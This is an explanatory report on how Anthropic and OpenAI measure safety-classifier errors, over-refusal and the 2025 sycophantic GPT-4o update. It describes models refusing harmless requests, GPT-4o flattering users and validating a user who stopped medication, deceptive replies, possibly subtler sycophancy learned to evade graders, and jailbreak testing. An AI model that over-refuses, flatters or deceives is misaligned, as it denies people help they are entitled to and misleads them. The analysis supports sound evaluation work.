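On September 1 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with revised hacking safeguards and told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average. In the same announcement, Anthropic described this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code to exploit them. Anthropic had trained the July classifier to block such searches, so those blocks were not false positives.

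Suppose there had been 100 interventions before the change, 30 of them vulnerability searches that the old rules were meant to block and 70 of them mistakes. If 40 remained afterwards, interventions would have fallen by 60%. But 30 of the 60 that disappeared would have been searches that the new policy allowed, so mistakes would have fallen only from 70 to 40, or 43%. Anthropic did not publish how much of the real reduction came from the new policy and how much from fewer mistakes.

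Anthropic measured the 60% reduction in interventions against Fable 5's previous safeguards, presumably the strict July version. If that version had raised interventions from 10 to 15 per 100 sessions, for example, a 60% cut would bring them to 6, which is 40% below the June level. In June, a technique that got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities contributed to the model's suspension, but by September Anthropic allowed anyone to use the model to identify them.

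Anthropic still sends requests to its Opus models when they involve penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits or searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities. In the results it published for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Since the two are the same model, paddo attributes the 5.1-point gap to hacking safeguards that fired on tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic also acknowledged that its safeguards probably lowered Fable 5.1's scores.

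Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the stricter classifiers' interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

Anthropic again released one model in two versions, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026). The company kept strong hacking and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and expanded both verification programs for access to Mythos 5.2.

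### How many harmful requests now get through

Counting fallbacks can't show whether a looser classifier misses more harmful requests. In the invented example, the company could cut false flags from 8,000 to 1,200 by retraining the classifier or by raising the threshold to 0.5. Users would notice the same improvement either way, but with the higher threshold the classifier would miss five harmful requests instead of one.

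Anthropic's August announcement doesn't give a miss rate. The company wrote that it had verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful biology and for research that could be used for good or harm. Its diagram shows the boundary closer to the harmful side than before, with a narrower safety margin. Anthropic says the classifier is better at distinguishing the two kinds of request, which is plausible given the retraining, but the diagram doesn't show how much of the 85% came from that improvement and how much from accepting more risk.

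The company has published far more about deliberate attacks. Before the June launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic had two outside organisations test its hacking safeguards, ran automated tests with the security firm Gray Swan, and found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. These results are reassuring about the attacks the testers tried, but they don't measure how often the classifiers miss a harmful request in ordinary traffic, where someone may phrase it as routine research.

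A correct flag doesn't guarantee that the request fails, because the request goes to Opus instead of being refused outright. paddo points out that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. The harm should be smaller, since Anthropic chose the fallback models for their weaker abilities.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, between May 2025 and April 2026, its biology classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its replies. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged chats. About 50,000 people had access with the classifiers off, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A low flag rate could have meant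 either that the contractors were harmless or that the classifiers were off.

To find out what had got through, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from people the company had asked to attack the model, and 62 from others. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the attack transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Sonnet 5 could have missed something, and Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind were now more likely. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the same disclosures, makes a related complaint about the company's checks on its models' own behaviour. Anthropic had run one evaluation 141,006 times with unintended internet access, and noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

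The same kind of review could measure what Fable's looser classifiers let through. Anthropic could run the June biology classifier in shadow mode beside the August one and have a grader read only the requests on which they disagree, which in the invented example would be about 6,800 requests instead of 100,000. Anthropic had the data for such a comparison because, when it launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, partly to help it find false positives. It will have less of this data in future. Since Fable 5.1, eligible business customers can use the model without Anthropic keeping their data, and under a system Anthropic is introducing in stages, customers will store the records themselves and do any human review.

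## Unnecessary refusals in ChatGPT

When ChatGPT itself writes that it can't help, the refusal comes from the model's training. Anthropic can loosen a classifier without changing Claude, but OpenAI has no score threshold to adjust for these refusals. OpenAI has to find out which harmless requests the model refuses and train it to answer them, and that training can also make it answer harmful requests.

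### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The usual offline evaluation for over-refusal is a list of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (2023) uses this method, and one of its prompts asks about Harry Potter's criminal history. Several leading models of the time refused many such prompts. *XSTest* attributes these refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning the models reacted too strongly to particular words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 dismissed a question about how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful". Claude's refusal to help "kill a process" looks like the same fault.

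*OR-Bench* (2024) introduced an automated pipeline that generates large numbers of prompts to test for over-refusal. It counts a refusal as an over-refusal if a safe and plausible answer exists, even when the request is borderline, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. A company's own policy may rule out some of these answers.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models had come close to perfect scores on the older test sets by 2026, and that measured refusal rates depend heavily on how researchers count. A search for stock refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, but model graders that read the replies put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. The phrase search undercounted Claude Opus 5's refusals, at 7.0% against the graders' 11.5%,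 because Opus 5 declines in more conversational language. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% and Opus 5 itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the classifier, and retraining Opus 5 would not have removed it.

A model can also pass general refusal tests and still refuse specialists' harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) ran the same 141 biology research prompts five times on each of three successive versions of Claude Opus. The refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6% with Opus 4.7. The new version refused no additional dual-use requests (ones that could serve either research or harm), because the earlier versions already refused all of them.

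None of these prompt sets can measure how often real users get refusals. Whoever writes the prompts also has to guess which harmless requests a model will refuse. In 2026, OpenAI illustrated needless refusals with a question about archery, which few people would have thought to test.

### Refusals in public chat logs

Outside researchers have looked for refusals in two public collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a research site where visitors chose among many models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that about 2.5% of replies in the LMSYS sample were refusals, compared with under 1% in WildChat.

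*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) found higher rates in ordinary WildChat traffic, where a grader labelled 4.2% of GPT-4o's replies, 5.7% of GPT-4o mini's and 1.9% of GPT-4.1 mini's as refusals. Part of the gap probably comes from the data, since *RAW* used a fuller release of WildChat that keeps conversations flagged by a moderation system. The choice of grader matters at least as much. Among GPT-4o mini's conversations with some sign of risk, the main grader found 978 refusals and a second grader found 339. GPT-4o mini often declines part of a request and helps with the rest, and graders disagree about whether that is a refusal.

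These figures are not over-refusal rates, because they all include refusals that the company wanted. They also include refusals unrelated to safety. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 WildChat conversations about programming and found an explicit refusal in 138 of them, or 30.7%. Many of these refusals concerned what the model was able to do, and the reasons it gave were not always correct. The rate is far higher than for programming chats in general, because the sample favoured conversations in which the model had not simply written a program.

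Kireyev mainly wanted to measure how refusals affect users. Simply comparing refused users with answered ones is misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. With Koala, an early open model, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely than answered users to send another message, but the gap was only 3 points after adjusting for the content of their prompts.

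The adjustment works because chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. GPT-4 Turbo received an identically worded request for a cartoon plot in 10 conversations and refused it in nine. Kireyev compared users whose prompts were nearly the same and checked whether they wrote again. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and traffic with enough data, a refusal clearly cut the share of users who continued, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4, and was 7.6 points for GPT-4o in ordinary traffic.

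Of the refused users who wrote again, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried a jailbreak. These users were mostly enthusiasts writing in English on free research sites, with models that are now old, so the percentages may not hold for ChatGPT. The method would work on ChatGPT conversations, though, and costs about 30 cents per 1,000.

### Grading the answer instead of the question

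In August 2025 OpenAI changed how it trains ChatGPT to handle risky requests. Until then it had taught its models to judge each request and either comply in full or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this approach fails in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the electrical details of setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered in full when the question was worded like an engineering exercise, but gave a one-line refusal when a blunter version asked for the same information.

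OpenAI made the change because of dual-use subjects such as biology and hacking, where a general answer is often safe but a detailed one is not. On such questions, a model that can only comply fully or refuse will either give unsafe detail or withhold safe information. Under the new approach, which OpenAI calls safe completions, the model gives as much help as the policy allows. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour so that replies are judged by whether they would make the harm materially easier. ChatGPT may now describe in broad terms how car thieves work, for example, but it should still refuse someone who states an intention to do harm.

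The training begins with example replies of three kinds: a direct answer, a partial answer that stays general, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one model then scores each reply for safety from 0 to 1, with the lowest scores for the most serious violations. Another scores it for helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two:

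reward = helpfulness × safety

Here is how the formula might treat five replies to the question about car thieves (the scores are invented).

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
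| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

If OpenAI added the scores instead, the bare refusal would earn 1.1 and the step-by-step instructions 1.0, so a model could do fairly well by refusing everything. Multiplying them gives the bare refusal almost no reward. When a request is harmless, every ordinary reply has a safety score of 1, so the reward equals the helpfulness score and an answer earns more than a refusal. This works only if the safety grader classifies the request as harmless. If it marks down a good answer to a harmless question, training will teach the model to give less help.

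Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's production traffic, collecting four replies per prompt from each model. GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe completions, gave safe replies 9 percentage points more often than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points more often on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the team also trained a pair that differed only in the safety method. In that pair, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the rest.

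Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 and a reply that offers safety information scores 2, so much of the gain probably came from more informative refusals. On harmless prompts, where over-refusal would show up, the gain in the matched pair was small.

Human reviewers also compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of pairs and o3 in 32%. Their judgement matters because they did not see the rewritten policy. OpenAI's automated grader presumably applied that policy, which would favour the model trained on it.

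OpenAI therefore used real traffic to test the change. It argued for the change because judging users' intent works poorly, and it published no rate of unnecessary refusals in ChatGPT's logs from before or after it.

### GPT-5.3 Instant

On March 3, 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model. The launch announcement, *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), attributes the change partly to feedback that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could safely answer, or sounded preachy. OpenAI said GPT-5.3 Instant "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals".

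Its example is a request for help calculating trajectories for long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant agreed to explain the physics but declined to help with hitting a real target, listed the safe kinds of help it could offer, and asked whether the question was about a game or real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the arrow's speed and weight and began calculating. The older reply looks much like a safe completion given to someone who didn't need one. A count of outright refusals would not include it, because GPT-5.2 Instant eventually supplied the formulas.

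OpenAI did not publish the number of complaints, the share of conversations with an unnecessary refusal, or the size of the reduction. It also gave no rate in December 2025, when it reported that GPT-5.2 Instant had refused fewer requests for sexualised text than its predecessor in internal testing. The March announcement does include figures for factual errors. On conversations that users had flagged for such errors, the rate of false statements fell by 22.5% with web access and 9.6% without. OpenAI could have built the same kind of test from conversations that users flagged for unnecessary refusals.

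The safety report published that day, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), shows lower scores (the share of replies that did not break the policy) in several categories on its set of hard production conversations. Two months later, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gave new scores for the same models, which helps separate real declines from noise.

| Category | GPT-5.2 Instant, March | GPT-5.3 Instant, March | GPT-5.2 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, May |
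|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.926 | 0.866 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806 |
| Self-harm | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.965 | 0.926 | 0.959 | 0.925 | 0.934 |
| Graphic violence | 0.852 | 0.781 | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.703 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.832 | 0.921 | 0.947 | 0.927 | 0.957 |

In March, 13.4% of GPT-5.3 Instant's replies broke the sexual-content rules, up from 7.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant. For self-harm, the share rose from 7.7% to 10.5%. Both increases appear again in the May figures. The worse result on graphic violence does not, and neither does the apparent improvement on nonviolent wrongdoing, so differences of that size can be due to chance.

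OpenAI justified each decline separately. It considered the declines in both violence categories statistically weak. The May scores support this for graphic violence, but less clearly for violent wrongdoing. For sexual content, it relied on other safeguards in ChatGPT that act on the model's output. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the model did not support adult content, so the lower score did not result from a more permissive policy. For self-harm, OpenAI had reviewed replies during online experiments with real users and seen no increase in undesirable ones. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

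The online result is less reassuring than it sounds because bad replies about self-harm are rare in ordinary traffic. If they occurred in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and the experiment covered 100,000, the old model would produce about 10 bad replies. If the new model were worse by the same proportion as on the hard set, it would produce about 14, a difference that often occurs by chance. OpenAI published neither the size of the experiment nor the rate it observed.

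These scores also can't confirm that unnecessary refusals fell. A model that refused every request would score a perfect 1.000.

In May, GPT-5.5 Instant again scored lower on sexual content and graphic violence, and OpenAI found both declines statistically significant. OpenAI again pointed to additional safeguards for sexual content. Its results for disallowed content did not include a measure of over-refusal.

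### Why complaints favour looser models

Unnecessary refusals are easier to find than answers that should have been refused. A user who is wrongly refused notices immediately and can click thumbs-down, post a screenshot or try again, and graders can find the refusal in the log. A user who receives an answer that the policy forbids has usually got what they asked for, so they have no reason to report it. Graders may also miss it, because in the log it looks like any other helpful reply.

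Suppose a model makes 1,000 unnecessary refusals and gives 1,000 forbidden answers in a day, and 2% of the users wrongly refused complain. The company gets 20 complaints that the model is too strict and perhaps none that it is too lax. If an update halves the unnecessary refusals but doubles the forbidden answers, complaints drop to 10 and the update looks like a success, even though total errors have risen from 2,000 to 2,500.

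Kireyev cites Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two replies. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, compared with 36% for other replies. Voters who dislike refusals will mark down correct ones as well as mistaken ones, so an A/B test based on preferences would favour the model that refuses less.

Complaints are also a poor measure of over-refusal. In both public collections, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found refusals about equally common whether the user's feedback was positive or negative, and Kireyev's results suggest that some users leave after a refusal. A random sample of conversations gives a better estimate of refusals, but forbidden answers are often too rare to appear in one. OpenAI found GPT-5.3 Instant's drop in performance on sexual content and self-harm by testing it on a set of hard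 conversations. Mistakes matter most when the user is in distress, and OpenAI had worked separately on those conversations in 2025.

### Both errors in one chart

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI tested both how safely the model handled harmful requests and how helpfully it answered legitimate ones on topics that are sensitive or easy to misread. Astra did better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one measure and no worse on the other. OpenAI also found it less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats. The two measures together are better evidence than the GPT-5.3 Instant scores, because a model can't do well on both by refusing everything or answering everything.

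OpenAI presented the result as a chart and again gave no rate for ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter account of the launch, repeats the finding without a figure. It also reports that OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious, on a broader range of dual-use topics, with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A user flagged by mistake, such as a chemistry teacher, could get far more refusals than the chart suggests.

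## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

A/B tests of user preferences can favour a model that refuses too little or one that flatters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users in an A/B test preferred the new version. Three days after the update reached all users, OpenAI began to withdraw it because ChatGPT had become sycophantic.

OpenAI published a short explanation within days and a longer one on May 2. A later New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes the debate inside the company before the release. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whose recollections differ from OpenAI's version.

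### How ChatGPT's replies changed

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave few details. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, posted that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT praised everything. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that they "might actually be closer to that than you realize", according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima.

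Goldman (2025) described a more ordinary case in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. When Goldman asked for feedback on an outline, ChatGPT called the material "absolutely pivotal" and praised Goldman's instincts. Goldman enjoyed this at first, then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea.

Some replies were dangerous. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, one user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". An editor at The Verge entered the same text and got a more measured reply. The screenshot of the original exchange could still be genuine, because ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random and can draw on a user's earlier chats. But screenshots can't show how common such replies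 were, and neither of OpenAI's explanations gave a rate.

In its second explanation, OpenAI said that, as well as flattering users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that many more people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice over the previous year, and that its safety work had not prioritised this use.

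### Withdrawing the update

OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday, April 27, to act. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous model on Monday. Free users had the older version back by Tuesday, and Altman promised that paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

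A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he claimed were ChatGPT's system prompts from before and after OpenAI revised them. The first included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the second an instruction to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the texts are genuine, the first prompt may have made the flattery worse, although OpenAI did not list it among the causes.

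The new prompt could soften the behaviour but probably couldn't remove it. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that training a model to be sycophantic puts the tendency in its parameters, and an instruction won't erase it.

Restoring the older model didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which staff called GG, and described its behaviour as "more balanced". But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. It also adjusted the system prompt of the model that remained in use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

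### OpenAI's diagnosis

For each update to GPT-4o, engineers develop many small changes, test them separately and combine the successful ones into a single model. The April update combined changes to how training used feedback from users, how the model handled memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier chats) and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

One change was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not explain what the primary signal measures.

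In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People usually rate a reply soon after reading it, before they have acted on it. For example, someone may click thumbs-up when ChatGPT calls their business plan excellent, then discover a flaw in the plan a year later when the business fails. The training signal would include only the thumbs-up.

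The new signal could outweigh the old one. For example, suppose the model writes two replies to someone with a weak business plan. The frank reply explains the flaws, and the flattering one praises the plan.

| Reply | Primary signal | Thumbs signal |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the training procedure multiplies the thumbs score by a weight, *w*, and adds it to the primary score, the rewards are:

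frank = 0.8 + 0.4*w*

flattering = 0.6 + 0.9*w*

With no thumbs signal, the frank reply scores 0.2 higher. Raising *w* adds more to the flattering reply's score, and the two scores are equal when 0.5*w* = 0.2, or *w* = 0.4. At a weight of 0.3 the frank reply scores higher, 0.92 to 0.87, but at 0.5 the flattering reply does, 1.05 to 1.00. A modest increase in the weight reverses which reply the training encourages. Because reinforcement learning repeats this over many prompts, even a small advantage can lead the model to flatter users routinely.

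The example can also show how two changes might each pass a test alone but fail it when combined. Suppose the thumbs weight is 0.3, and a change to memory raises the flattering reply's primary score from 0.6 to 0.68, perhaps because praise that mentions the user's earlier projects looks more relevant.

| Changes included | Frank reply's reward | Flattering reply's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.60 |
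| Thumbs signal only | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Memory change only | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Engineers who tested each change separately would see the frank reply win both times. OpenAI's real signals are certainly more complicated, and the company has not published their weights or how it combines them.

Some outside observers were surprised that OpenAI had only just begun to use the thumbs data this way, and Willison noted that the company had been collecting it for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This argument is weaker for thumbs-up clicks, which can reward a pleasant reply whether or not it is correct.

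### Why the checks before release failed

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety with some users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that did best with users was called HH, and it became the April 25 update.

The offline evaluations looked good because none of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. They covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that OpenAI's own Model Spec had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. Staff had been researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but had not turned that work into release tests. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

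The safety evaluations could stop a launch, but they focused on harm a malicious user might cause with the model's help. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Someone who asks for an opinion on a bad plan isn't malicious, and the question may not look high-stakes. OpenAI measured false statements and deception too, but mostly to track progress over time.

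HH did well in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. The test couldn't reveal the fault because it and the new reward signal both relied partly on thumbs-up clicks. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well on both. Choosing the most popular of several versions also favours flattery, even if no engineer intends it.

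The result also casts doubt on the plan in OpenAI's first explanation to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. HH would also have won on return visits, an obvious way to estimate that satisfaction.

The public reaction was very different from the A/B test result. People in the test saw only their own conversations, so some may have thought the praise was deserved. After the release, users could compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT praised everybody. In addition, the complaints came from the most vocal users, who may have disliked flattery more than most.

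The last check was what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as the Model Spec intends. By OpenAI's account, some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

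If those employees are right, the testers found the problem and the company overruled them. In that case, a sycophancy evaluation might have helped mainly by giving the testers a number to weigh against the A/B results. OpenAI acknowledged that it released the update because of positive signals from users, and said this was "the wrong call".

### How strong the evidence for the diagnosis is

OpenAI described its May 2 diagnosis as an early assessment, and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". The rollback showed that something in the update had made ChatGPT more sycophantic, but because it removed every change at once, it couldn't show which was responsible.

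An ablation would be the usual way to find out which changes caused the sycophancy. Engineers would retrain the model without one of the changes and measure how much sycophancy remained. Testing all eight combinations of the three changes, each included or left out, would show whether the thumbs signal could cause the problem by itself or only in combination with another change. OpenAI has not published such a test. It did report that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

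Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They report that teams examined what had gone into HH after the release and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Their account agrees with OpenAI's emphasis on feedback, but it is based on interviews and includes no measurements.

The thumbs signal is also unlikely to be the whole cause, because GG was already sycophantic before OpenAI added it. Older approval data may explain part of this. According to To Vima, people involved in GPT-4o's training told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices. If users tended to choose the more flattering answer, GPT-4o could have been learning to flatter for months, and the new signal would then have made that tendency much stronger.

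The right fix depends on the cause. If the thumbs signal was mainly responsible, OpenAI could reduce its weight. If training on users' choices had already made GPT-4o sycophantic, removing the thumbs signal would leave much of the problem. If a combination of changes caused the problem, engineers would have to test every combined model for sycophancy, even if each change had done well on its own. A sycophancy test before release would help in all three cases.

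### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. The promise applied even when the evidence was only indirect or came from testers' impressions, and even when A/B results looked good. If the company had followed this rule in April, the testers' doubts could have stopped HH.

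OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, improve its A/B tests, give hands-on testing more weight and explain the known limitations of each update. In some cases, volunteers would try a new model before its release. In its first explanation of the update, the company had also promised to let users choose among several default personalities.

The clearest evidence of change is in the safety report for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward signal that penalised sycophancy and published scores from two kinds of test.

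| Model | Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | Change in sycophantic replies in early A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent GPT-4o | 0.145 | Baseline |
| GPT-5, main model | 0.052 | Down 69% for free users, 75% for paid users |
| GPT-5, thinking model | 0.040 | Not reported |

For the A/B figures, OpenAI measured how many replies in a random sample from real conversations were sycophantic, which its April test had not done. It also asked whether users liked the replies. The baseline was the most recent GPT-4o, so the figures don't compare GPT-5 with the withdrawn April version. OpenAI also did not report how common sycophantic replies were in the baseline, so the figures don't show how many remained.

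The offline score is also weaker evidence if OpenAI used similar graders for training and testing, because GPT-5 may have learned partly to avoid what the graders detect. Adler had warned in April that training against sycophancy might instead teach a model not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the same concern, though it describes the move to subtler sycophancy as a large improvement in the short term.

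OpenAI's later safety reports contain less evidence about sycophancy. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) has no sycophancy score. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August 2026 models, have no section on the subject. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-5 improvement lasted.

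OpenAI has expanded its published tests of related behaviour, adding emotional reliance and signs of delusion or mania to its standard checks before release. It also estimated that GPT-5.2's thinking model was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, compared with 7.7% for its predecessor.

There is less evidence that behaviour problems now block launches. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 although both of its models scored slightly worse on emotional reliance in offline tests than the versions they replaced. The faster model still did better than the August version of GPT-5. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in August 2026, the new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, with 9.9% of its messages breaking the rules, compared with 3.3% before. OpenAI released it after finding no increase in undesirable replies during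 online experiments.

In early online measurements of GPT-5.1, the thinking model improved on emotional reliance, but the faster model appeared to get worse. OpenAI had little statistical confidence in that decline because such replies are rare and its A/B tests are small. The company therefore launched both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol despite warnings from its own tests, as it had launched HH despite its testers' doubts. Unlike in April 2025, its online evidence included checks of the replies themselves as well as signs of users' approval.

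These releases don't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, which left room for judgement about how serious a problem must be to block a launch. OpenAI probably wouldn't publish a safety report for a launch it had blocked, so outsiders mostly see the models that passed. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had introduced alignment tests that could block even internal use of GPT-6 Astra. But it introduced them alongside security measures for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, so they are weak evidence of how the company would treat flattery.

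The promise about personalities is easier to check, because by January 2026 users could choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. People who dislike a cheerful chatbot can therefore avoid one, but this doesn't settle how OpenAI should limit flattery for those who choose one.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and many users disliked the change. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

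In April, vocal users wanted less praise from the model, but in August, vocal users wanted the warmer model back. OpenAI could have cited either group as evidence of what people wanted, but neither group's complaints could show how the model affected people who never complained, including those whose delusions it encouraged.

Some users credited GPT-4o with helping them through a crisis. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told The Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Others blamed it for severe harm. By early 2026 a California judge had agreed to consolidate 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. In October 2025 Altman described GPT-4o as a model that some users loved and that harmed others.

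OpenAI also had commercial reasons to listen to the people who wanted a warmer chatbot. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In a later memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. That could mean anything from detecting errors to repeating April's mistake, depending on which signals OpenAI uses and how it checks them.

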